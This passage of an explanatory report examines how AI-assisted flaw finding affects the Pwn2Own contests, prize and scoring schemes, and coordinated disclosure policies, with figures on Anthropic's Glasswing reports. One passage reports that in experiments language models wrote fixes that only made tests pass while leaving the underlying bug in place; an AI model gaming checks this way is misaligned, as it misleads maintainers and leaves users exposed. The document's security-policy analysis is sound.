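A longer chain is more likely to include a known flaw, the problem XBOW had with Google. If each flaw independently has a probability q of being known, the probability that all n flaws in an entry are new is (1 − q)ⁿ. The values of q in this table are invented.

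| Flaws in the entry | All new if q = 0.1 | All new if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 4 | 66% | 24% |

Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025) describes a four-flaw chain against a Philips Hue Bridge, which controls smart lights. One of the four flaws matched a previous entry.

The table gives the chance of a reduction but not its size, which the rules leave to ZDI. In the two Berlin collisions above, the entry with one known flaw out of two kept three quarters of its points, and the entry whose only flaw was known kept half. Both fit a pattern in which the points are divided equally among the flaws and each known flaw earns half of its portion. If that pattern holds generally, a three-flaw Pixel chain with one known flaw would still earn 25 points out of 30. A chain would then lose points more often than a single flaw but lose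 a smaller share each time, and the average share lost would be the same for both. Two entries are too few to establish the pattern, and the cash awards don't fit it as closely.

The effect on a chain is much worse if the maker has already fixed one of its flaws. ZDI installs the latest updates on every target, so a team that can't replace that flaw has no working entry.

This makes waiting risky. Suppose a chain uses three flaws, and each week there is a 2% chance that someone else reports any given flaw and the maker fixes it. The chain then has a 55% chance of surviving ten weeks. If AI helps other researchers find flaws twice as fast, that chance falls to 29%. But if AI also lets the team build its chain in the last week before the contest, the chain only has to survive one week, and its chance rises to 88% even at the faster rate. AI can therefore help a team that finds and exploits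 flaws quickly, while hurting a team that relies on an old collection.

Trend Micro cites Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, as an example of this risk. Ollama changes so often that a contestant may spend weeks on an exploit and then find that it fails on the newest version.

The calculations assume that the flaws in a chain are independent, but people who search with the same model may find all of them. For the same average q, this clustering makes an entirely new chain more likely than the table shows, because the known flaws are concentrated in fewer chains. But q itself is probably higher if many teams use the same model.

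### Berlin: more exploits than places

Registration for Berlin closed on 7 May, and ZDI received nearly 100 entries in the final 72 hours. According to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), for the first time in the programme's 19 years, ZDI turned away researchers who had working zero-day chains.

ZDI could not simply add more attempts, because contestants have to be present and staff have to check each exploit. Childs counted 22 entries on the first day. At that rate, the three-day contest would have needed four and a half days for the entries from those 72 hours alone.

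Childs told Security Point Break that the increase was the "direct result" of researchers using AI to find flaws and write their registration documents. The choice of targets was a second cause, since Berlin had separate categories for AI databases, coding agents, programs that run models locally, and Nvidia's AI software. Childs expected these categories to attract many entries but underestimated how many would arrive late.

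Security Point Break also reports that submissions to ZDI rose 450% in a year. This figure covers the programme that buys flaws all year, and it doesn't measure growth in contest entries or how many submissions were correct. ZDI now uses AI agents to sort reports and filter out poor ones so that, in Childs's example, an analyst looks at 20 cases instead of 1,000.

An unverified community count put the number of people turned away above 150. One group, xchglabs, reportedly had 86 flaws ready in AI and other software, and began reporting them to the makers after ZDI rejected its entries.

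Another rejected researcher, who uses the name ggwhyp, had a full chain from a web page in Firefox to running code on Windows. After the rejection, ggwhyp reported it to Mozilla, which fixed the flaws in Firefox 150.0.3 during the week of the contest. Childs confirmed that the fix eliminated other Firefox entries that ZDI had accepted. A Firefox entry could earn up to $100,000 and 10 points.

ZDI refused ggwhyp's entry to save time, and lost several other entries as a result. If ZDI had accepted it, at least some of the teams that shared a flaw would probably have had a collision and a smaller award instead of no exploit at all. The fix seems to have come out before the first day, so the other teams could withdraw without losing points.

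Firefox users benefited from the rejection because they got the fix before the contest. If ggwhyp had saved the chain for the contest, Mozilla would not have learned about the flaws until then.

Contestants in Berlin still produced 47 zero-days and won $1,298,250. Orange Tsai of DEVCORE won the largest browser prize, $175,000, by combining four logic flaws to escape Microsoft Edge's sandbox. A logic flaw is a mistake in what a program decides to do, rather than in how it handles memory.

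### Ireland: limits on who could enter

For Ireland, ZDI required contestants to have earned at least $15,000 from it through contests or its regular programme, though it could also choose up to ten newcomers who had not earned that much. It capped the contest at 80 entries, with no more than five per contestant or company. Childs said the changes were meant to keep the contest fair after the large number of late registrations in Berlin.

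*Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026), published the day before the contest, reports more than 60 entries, with more phone entries than ever. The contest ended with 98 zero-days and $1,262,000 in awards (Gibson, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, 2026).

Muncaster (2026), in *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One*, reports 32 vulnerabilities from the first day. Antipov (2026), in *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн*, reports 98 vulnerabilities and more than $1.26 million in prizes over all three days. The last day accounted for 21 of those vulnerabilities and $641,000, so about a fifth of the flaws earned about half of the money.

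The Pixel 10 explains most of that imbalance. Three teams attacked it remotely on the last day:

- Ikotas Labs chained several flaws and won the full $300,000, which put it in first place.
- Xint received $150,000 because its exploit partly relied on a known flaw.
- A third team received $112,500 for a chain of two flaws.

The Google Pixel 10 exploits together earned $562,500, nearly 45% of all the prize money. *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) led its coverage of the contest with the phone.

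The prize for a remote attack on the Galaxy S26 was only $50,000, and contestants broke into that phone six times in the first two days. Another team, BunkyoWesterns, did it on the last day with two flaws, one already known, and received $8,250. AI had not made every target easy enough to attract an entry. Nobody registered for the iPhone 17, though it carried the same $300,000 prize as the Pixel. It may have been too hard to attack in time, or people who had a chain may have preferred a buyer who paid more.

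The number of zero-days rose 34% from 73 at the 2025 contest in Ireland, and the prize money rose 23% from about $1,024,000. Both increases are small next to the 450% rise in ZDI's submissions. The targets also changed, with new categories for health devices and coding agents. The contest's totals are therefore a poor measure of how many flaws AI is helping people find, since the contest's size depends on how many places it offers and which products it includes.

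### Which winners used AI

Trend Micro, which organised the contest, spoke to the teams in Berlin and found that most had used AI agents to examine targets, find flaws and develop exploits. Only a few had worked entirely without AI. Trend Micro had little reason to invent this, but its account describes the contestants as a group rather than individual teams.

ZDI's notices of results list the target, the type of flaw and the award, but not the tools, so they do not show whether DEVCORE used an agent to find the four Edge flaws or whether Ikotas Labs used one for the Pixel. Before the Berlin contest, Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs wrote about the flood of entries, saying that AI was causing mass discovery of zero-days, but that does not show how Tsuji worked. Xint probably used AI in Ireland, since it sells an AI system that searches code for flaws, but that does not establish how much of the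 Pixel exploit a model wrote.

The results also can't show whether AI helped anyone win. If nearly every team used it, the difference between winners and losers came from something else, such as skill, preparation, money or luck. Childs argued that advanced researchers still find flaws that AI code reviews miss. The contest confirms that people found new flaws in widely used products, but some of those people may have used AI.

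ZDI could collect better evidence by asking teams to state, in the paper it already requires, which models they used, at which stages, for how long and at what cost. Pwn2Own already verifies that the exploits work, which makes it a good place to study how people build them. If teams object that the answers would reveal their methods to rivals, ZDI could publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of successful entries in which a model wrote the first draft of the exploit.

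Finding simpler flaws now costs far less than some of the prizes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reports that in mid-October OpenAI used an unreleased model to find flaws in the Linux kernel. The model produced 948 working exploits that raise an ordinary user's privileges, at about $1,279 each. In Berlin the first exploit of this kind was worth $20,000, and even Kim's fourth-round award of $5,000 was nearly four times OpenAI's cost per exploit.

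OpenAI's figure comes from a large run with a model the public could not use, so a contestant could not have bought one exploit for $1,279. It also leaves out the cost of the staff who built the system. But if other teams reach similar costs, the contest could receive far more Linux entries than it has places for. Any flaw OpenAI reports could also collide with an entry someone is preparing.

### Fairness to newcomers

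ZDI has a strong argument for requiring past earnings. Before a contest, it has to decide which entries to accept, often from documents that an AI can write convincingly whether or not the exploit works. Someone who has earned $15,000 from ZDI has delivered real flaws before. ZDI can check those earnings in a few seconds, while an analyst could need hours to test an unfamiliar exploit.

The requirement is also not very high for people who already compete. In Berlin, one half-price award for a coding agent paid $20,000, which was enough to qualify. Researchers who never enter contests can qualify by selling flaws to ZDI during the year.

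The rule gives more weight to a contestant's record than to the quality of the exploit, so it is a much bigger obstacle for someone whose first important result is the one they want to show. A student who has built a Firefox chain with an AI agent may have no earlier sales. The ten discretionary places could help, but ZDI does not say how it chooses among newcomers. Selling smaller flaws to qualify takes months, and in that time the vendor may fix a flaw the chain depends on.

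The limit of five entries is easier to defend. It prevents a team with a large AI budget from taking dozens of places, and it treats newcomers and famous teams alike. A group like xchglabs could still bring its five best exploits and report the rest directly. The overall cap of 80 is also a matter of capacity.

That cap does not seem to have been the main constraint. The final schedule had a little over 60 entries, which appears to have left up to 20 places free. Some registrants may have withdrawn too late for ZDI to replace them, and three days at Berlin's pace would fit only about 66 attempts. But if ZDI refused newcomers while places were free, the earnings requirement excluded people without saving any time on stage. ZDI has not said how many newcomers applied.

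ZDI could make the system fairer by giving more places to newcomers and asking each for stronger evidence in advance, to screen out entries that have little or no working exploit. For example, a newcomer could record the exploit running on a fresh device, with a random code that ZDI has just supplied. The recording would not reveal the flaw, and an old or faked video would not contain the code. A contestant could still rig the device, so staff would have to check the exploit on stage as they do now.

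### What other contests reward

Pwn2Own pays for flaws that are still secret on the contest date, which encourages researchers to hoard them. A researcher who finds a flaw in July earns more by keeping it until October than by reporting it for a small bounty. The contest also encourages teams to bring more exploits, because later successes earn full points towards the title even if they earn little cash. Teams earn nothing for fixing flaws, so that work is left to the vendors, who have 90 days before ZDI publishes the flaws.

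Google's v8CTF pays $10,000 for a V8 exploit and has no contest date. The exploit must retrieve a secret from a server running V8, work at least 80% of the time and take less than five minutes on average. Only the first exploit for each flaw counts. For n-days, Google also pays only once for each version of V8 it puts on the server, so everyone with an exploit for a published flaw races for the same payment as soon as a new version appears.

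This rewards speed, because second place earns nothing. An agent that can turn a fix into an exploit overnight has an advantage over a person who needs a week. But v8CTF gives researchers less reason to hoard zero-days. Those who find their own flaw must report it to Google first and are exempt from the limit of one payment per version, so they can report early and still collect the reward.

The US defence research agency DARPA designed its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, around repairing software flaws. The contestants were automated systems that had to find and fix flaws without human help. DARPA had planted most of the flaws, so it knew where they were and could score the answers automatically. Pwn2Own can't score entries this way because they rely on previously unknown flaws.

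DARPA gave up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a correct fix. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline, so even a last-minute fix could earn more than an immediate discovery. Systems could also earn smaller amounts for judging other tools' reports and for matching a fix to the right flaw. They earned nothing extra for turning a flaw into an exploit or joining several flaws into a chain.

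DARPA then multiplied the points by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a system's submissions that were correct.

| Correct submissions | Accuracy factor | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | Almost none |
| 50% | 0.94 | 6% |
| 25% | 0.68 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 66% |

Under the formula, a system could be wrong half the time and lose only a sixteenth of its points. This leniency suited a contest with a deadline, because a system that waited for certainty would have found less. But a system that submitted nine wrong answers for every right one lost most of its score.

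The three schemes reward different uses of the same model:

| Scheme | What earns the reward | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own | A working exploit for secret flaws on a set date | Hoarding, and volume up to the entry limit |
| v8CTF | The first exploit for a flaw, with one n-day payment per version | Haste |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Correct findings and, above all, correct fixes, preferably early | Repair, with some haste |

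Chrome's bounty can also encourage hoarding, because it pays far more for a full chain than for separate flaws.

Fixing flaws is most useful to people who run the software, but prizes for fixes would not replace Pwn2Own. Unlike a list of corrected flaws, a full chain tests all the defences together, so it shows a phone maker whether an attacker can still get from a radio signal to the user's data. ZDI could keep that test and reduce hoarding by letting contestants register a flaw with the maker as soon as they find it, then compete later on the version that was current that day. Contestants would lose the excitement of breaking into the latest phone, and judges would have to maintain many old versions, but nobody would have to leave users exposed in order to win.

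DARPA's accuracy factor also suggests choosing among newcomers by how many of their reports were correct. The $15,000 requirement measures how much someone has sold, which favours people who have been selling for years. An accuracy record would show whether someone wastes the analysts' time, and a newcomer could build one by reporting a few small flaws.

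## Disclosure: reporting and publishing flaws found with AI

A researcher who has built an exploit chain knows about flaws in software that other people are still using. Most researchers follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report each flaw privately to the software's maker and withhold the details until a fix exists or an agreed deadline passes. Language models make this harder because they find flaws faster than many makers can fix them, and they help attackers find the same flaws or work them out from the fix.

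### How coordinated disclosure works

A typical case goes through six steps:

1. The researcher confirms that the flaw is real, often with a proof of concept.
2. The researcher sends the maker a private report with the affected versions, a way to reproduce the flaw and an account of what an attacker could gain.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a fix.
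4. The maker releases the fix, usually with a short advisory and a CVE number.
5. Users install the fix.
6. The researcher publishes the technical details.

Many researchers state the publication deadline in their first message to the software's maker. Project Zero (2019) describes a standard notice stating when the report would become public, with or without a fix. If the maker doesn't answer, the researcher can ask an outside coordinator, such as a national computer emergency team, to make contact.

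The deadline exists because fixing a flaw costs money and may embarrass the maker. Without a deadline, the maker can keep postponing the work while its users remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. But if the researcher published at once, attackers would have the details before any user had a fix. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the usual compromise is to publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after the fix if the maker finishes early, so that users have time to update.

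### Four written policies

On 13 November 2026, Google's Project Zero replaced its *90+30 policy*, under which a vendor had 90 days to release a fix and the details came out 30 days after that. Under the new rule, which Silvanovich (2026) calls "Full 90" in *Policy and Disclosure*, Project Zero publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

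The new rule favours makers that fix flaws quickly. If a maker releases a fix on day 47, its users now have 43 days to install it before the details appear, compared with 30 under the old rule. If the fix comes out on day 83, they have only a week.

Anthropic announced its own change three days later. For reports made from 1 January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90-day deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maker that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

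The Zero Day Initiative's (ZDI) *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days to fix flaws it buys during the year and 90 days to fix those from Pwn2Own. If a vendor misses the deadline without a reasonable explanation, ZDI publishes a limited advisory that includes ways to reduce the risk. ZDI also promises never to keep a flaw quiet just because the vendor doesn't want to fix it.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maker's consent, but it can publish without it if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maker is not acting on the report.

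| | Project Zero | ZDI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in December 2026 | 90 days | 120 days | 90 days | None |
| Later deadlines | 60 days in February 2027, 30 in January 2028 | No change in its policy | 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | No change in its policy |
| Flaws under attack | 7 days | 30 days for a critical flaw after a faulty fix; no general rule | 7 days, with up to 7 more | May publish without consent |
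| Full details | At the deadline, however recent the fix | Limited advisory if the maker misses the deadline | 45 days after a fix, 30 from 2027 | Usually when the maker agrees |
| Flaws found with AI | Same rule as for other flaws | Same rule as for other flaws | Human review of most reports, an AI label, and an agreed pace for large batches | Review by a security engineer |

Anthropic's new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, its free service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them. The gap is large because unreviewed findings now make up most of what Anthropic sends to maintainers.

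Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Anthropic gives makers 15 more days for less serious flaws and generally accepts the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity. Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the deadline, because an attacker is just as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. Exploit chains support Silvanovich's position. WPScan scored the WordPress injection flaw at 5.9, which would give its maker the extra 15 days, even though the flaw was half of a chain that gave strangers control of a website.

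### Glasswing: 23,000 candidates and 97 fixes

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. The partners found most of these in their own software, where outsiders cannot count them. At first the partners had to keep their findings within the programme. In May, Anthropic began letting them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as Quartz (2026) reported. The change matters because many companies use the same components, so a flaw that one partner finds may endanger organisations outside the programme.

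Anthropic's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by the same date. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, security firms had examined 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

If the same share of those held up, about 19,200 would be real flaws. If only half held up, about 10,600 would be. Echo, the software supply chain company that compiled the figures, warned that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample and may have been the best ones.

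Anthropic's figures show that reviewers had mostly examined candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. These made up 27% of all candidates but about 92% of the reviewed ones. Reviewers had examined only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 lower-rated candidates. About 94% of those 150 were real, so a low rating doesn't seem to mean that a candidate is probably false. But reviewers may have started with the clearest of the lower-rated reports.

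Later reviews give some reason for confidence. Between May and November, the firms examined about 4,500 more candidates and confirmed roughly 96%. If they had reviewed the best candidates first, the rate should have started to fall. But newer models may have produced better candidates in the meantime, and the firms were still prioritizing those rated high or critical.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a confirmed flaw as a true positive even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer does not intend to fix it, perhaps because no attacker could normally reach the code. A high true-positive rate therefore shows that the model rarely reports bugs that do not exist, but not how many of the reported bugs need a new fix.

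The model was much less reliable about severity. Help Net Security compares Mythos Preview's ratings with later ones for 27 flaws that had CVE numbers. The model had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating. It had overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 and understated one. In Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running jobs, it reported a critical flaw that the maintainers scored at 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would first need a privileged internal password. The source code alone doesn't show who holds such a password. A maintainer who worked through the reports in order of the model's severity ratings would have started with some that could wait.

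By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports but released only 97 fixes. They had fixed 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic offered three explanations: most reports were still well within the 90 days, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

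Companies that scanned their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of a commercial Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Their own paid staff could change the code, while an open-source report usually goes to a volunteer who has to understand it, agree on a fix and release it to outside users.

### The ledger in November

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. For each flaw, it first lists only a hash, a fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but after Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that they have not changed.

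Anthropic gave these totals for its open-source work on 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Over 164 days, the patched share of reported flaws rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of open reports grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to resolve the open reports even if Anthropic sent no more. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic misses some fixes and some reports will turn out not to need one.

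Anthropic's capacity to report flaws is a bottleneck, as is maintainers' capacity to handle them. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports had gone through outside review. Other people had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic says that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report. These flaws have no disclosure deadline, because the deadline starts when the maker receives a report.

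Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. This saves reviewers' time but moves the checking to the maintainers, whose experiences have differed. The maintainer of radare2 found no false alarms among 372 reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

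VulnCheck's figure of 217 fixes, which Poireault reported in Infosecurity Magazine, is much lower than Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck counted the ledger entries marked as fixed, whereas Anthropic's total includes every patch it knows about. The ledger's labels may be out of date. VulnCheck also calculated a fix rate of 0.6% by dividing its 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, but maintainers could hardly fix the nearly 33,000 candidates that nobody had reported to them.

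VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates, a label Anthropic uses when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. The duplicates show that there are fewer separate flaws than candidates, but they don't suggest that other researchers keep finding the same flaws.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found it only partly correct. The dashboard leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. This could be a large omission, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. But *Glasswing* supports VulnCheck's main complaint that Anthropic adds findings to the dashboard much faster than the open-source projects can remove them.

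### The case for shorter deadlines

Security researcher Himanshu Anand argues in a May 2026 post, excerpted in OODA Loop's *the 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, that the 90-day disclosure window belonged to a time when few people could find flaws and exploits took a long time to write. Language models have changed both conditions, so Anand wants vendors to treat every critical flaw as an emergency and fix it immediately.

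Several people may now find the same flaw. In a hypothetical case where there is a 1% chance each week that someone else finds a given flaw, the chance that this happens within 90 days is 12%. If models raise the weekly chance to 5%, the 90-day chance rises to 48%. Shortening the period to 30 days would reduce it to 20%.

The real rates of rediscovery are unknown. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve but gives no numbers. There are clear individual cases, though. Two groups found the WordPress injection flaw, and a single Firefox fix removed several teams' entries from Pwn2Own. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif and the security firm Wiz independently found critical flaws in PHP. All of these finders reported the flaw or took it to a contest, whereas an attacker would have kept it secret.

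The second argument is that attackers can find the flaw by comparing the code before and after the fix, as Hacktron did with Chromium. A language model makes this comparison much quicker. Silvanovich now assumes that attackers need no time to turn a fix into an exploit, while acknowledging that the assumption is imperfect. On that assumption, waiting another 30 days to publish the details protects nobody and can mislead users into thinking that the flaw is still secret.

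Project Zero also had a practical reason for the new rule. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. Under the new rule, it doesn't have to decide whether a maker's fix is good enough before it publishes, though it will still check fixes and report the results.

People who want faster fixes also cite two Linux kernel flaws from 2026, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. Calif used an existing Copy Fail exploit as the last step of its WordPress chain, and an attacker could have done the same on any unpatched server.

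### Why maintainers want more time

A shorter disclosure deadline protects users only if it leads the vendor to release a fix sooner. If the fix takes 60 days regardless, a 30-day deadline gives attackers a month to use the published details before it is available.

According to Anthropic, maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a high or critical flaw that Mythos Preview had found. A maintainer can easily handle one such report within 30 days, but not 372. Even at one fix a day, radare2's maintainer would need more than a year to fix that many. Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch. But a slower pace leaves more flaws unreported, and someone else may find them.

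Models can also write fixes, which Anthropic gives as one reason for the shorter deadlines. Mierczuk and colleagues provide evidence against relying on these fixes. In their experiments, which included Copy Fail, the models often added a check that made the tests pass but left the underlying mistake in place. A maintainer who accepts such a fix may close the report and leave users open to attack, so people still have to review the code, which is the slow part of the work.

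Products that use a shared component can be slow to adopt its fixes, a delay that Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the "upstream patch gap". This delay left Discourse with a vulnerable image library and Ubuntu without the Linux networking fix. Since 2025 Project Zero has named the affected maker and product soon after it sends a report, without giving details, so that companies whose products depend on the affected one know a fix is coming.

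Google heard similar objections before it changed its disclosure deadline. The vendors it consulted warned that shortening the deadline suddenly would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also feared that companies would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones, and that some would give up on a deadline they could not meet. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages.

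Anthropic has had difficulty enforcing disclosure deadlines. When it announced the 30-day limit, it had still not published serious flaws that it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier. It gave those maintainers another 30 days.

The evidence supports short deadlines for companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft, which have security staff and can send updates directly to users. It is much weaker for a volunteer with hundreds of reports to handle, who cannot work faster even if a researcher threatens to publish. For volunteer projects like this, help with reviewing and testing fixes would probably shorten the delay more than a new deadline would.

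OpenAI's work on the PHP flaws is an example of such help. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while OpenAI, Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others provided research and prepared defences before the flaws became public. OpenAI then used the case to develop a five-stage plan in which maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). The effort took about two months, twice as long as Anthropic normally allows for a serious flaw. Few projects will receive this much attention.

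### How many flaws attackers use

In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit that they had probably built with AI. A disclosure deadline can't protect users when criminals find a flaw first. The case supports searching for flaws quickly and limiting what an attacker can do with one, more than it supports any particular deadline.

Attackers still ignore most flaws. VulnCheck estimates that the share they exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). But the catalogue of public flaws had more than doubled to over 100,000 by mid-November, so 1.4% now amounts to about 1,400 flaws, roughly twice as many as the year before.

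VulnCheck has identified attacks on only two of the 442 flaws whose CVE entries credit Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the usual rate. The difference is too small to mean much, and it has at least two possible explanations. Many of the flaws may be unattractive to attackers, as VulnCheck's criticism suggests, or maintainers may have fixed them before attackers could use them, which is the purpose of coordinated disclosure.

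Because the share is only 1.4%, overloaded maintainers have a reason to prioritize reports instead of handling them in order of arrival. But it is hard to predict which flaws will belong to that 1.4%, because a flaw that is useless alone may become useful when someone finds the other parts of a chain.

### Reporting the parts of a chain

None of the four policies has a special rule for chains. A researcher who finds the first flaw in January and the last in March has to decide whether to report each one immediately or wait and report the whole chain.

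Waiting to report the flaws until the chain is complete lets the researcher prove how serious they are, and a complete chain can earn far more than its parts, as Google's bounty shows. But the first flaw stays unfixed for two extra months, and the maker's deadline for fixing it doesn't start until the researcher reports it.

Reporting the flaws in a chain separately can make each one look harmless. A vendor that receives only a report about a flaw in Chrome's crash handler may give it low priority, reasoning that an attacker would first have to control the renderer. The researcher can prevent this by stating in each report what an attacker needs before using the flaw and what the attacker gains from it.

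Exploit chains often combine flaws in software maintained by different groups. Calif's chain, for example, used flaws in WordPress, PHP and Linux. Each group needs the details of its own flaw and a description of the chain, but not a working exploit for the other flaws. If every group received the complete attack, more people could leak it.

The first fix usually breaks the chain, which can make the remaining flaws seem less urgent than they are. For example, if a chain has three flaws and each independently has an 80% chance of being fixed by the deadline, there is a 99% chance that at least one is fixed, stopping the original attack, but only a 51% chance that all three are. In nearly half of such cases, the maker could announce that the published chain no longer works while at least one of its flaws remains for someone else to use.

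If a vendor patches only one flaw in an exploit chain, an attacker who has the others needs to replace only that one. Vendors should therefore first fix the flaw for which attackers have the fewest substitutes, and keep fixing the rest after the demonstrated chain stops working.

### When to publish the whole attack

Flaws reported on different dates also have different publication dates. Suppose a team reports three flaws to Project Zero on days 0, 40 and 80. Under Full 90, the details of the first flaw appear on day 90, when the maker of the third product has had only ten days to work on a fix. Publishing the first flaw on schedule is reasonable, because a deadline only works if it is enforced. But attackers could learn what to look for next from an account of how all three flaws fit together, so the team should wait to publish that account until the last fix is out and users have had time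 to install it.

Researchers in 2026 differed widely in when they published. XBOW explained its Chrome chain 40 days after Google fixed the V8 flaw. Searchlight Cyber waited three days after the WordPress fix. Calif released working code for its longer chain while the PHP flaw was still open. Anthropic described its Linux attack before some major distributions had the fix, but withheld the exploit.

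Publishing an exploit lets defenders test whether their systems are safe, lets other researchers check the claim, and keeps the maker from dismissing the flaw as theoretical. But working code also helps attackers who could not have written it, and they can use it against anyone who is slow to update.

Silvanovich's argument that secrecy ends with the fix is strongest for a single flaw. A fix shows where the mistake was, but not how to combine it with others. Most of the early public WordPress exploits stopped at the database for this reason, although skilled teams rebuilt the entire chain over the weekend. Withholding the method therefore delayed attackers by days at most, and mainly the weaker ones, but that delay matters to a site owner who installs updates on Monday.

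A researcher can keep most of the benefits of publishing by releasing the details in stages. On the day of the fix, users need to know which update to install, how urgent it is and whether they can switch off the affected feature. Defenders can also have a test that detects the flaw without exploiting it. The researcher can explain the cause of each flaw at that flaw's own deadline, and describe how to chain the flaws after the last fix has spread. If attackers are already using the full chain, withholding the details does little to protect users, and the researcher should give them to defenders sooner.

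Researchers can still get credit for their work despite the delay. A team could publish a hash of its complete write-up on the day it reports the flaws and reveal the text months later, as Anthropic's ledger shows. The hash would prove that the text had not changed, but the maker or an independent tester would still have to run the exploit to confirm that it works.
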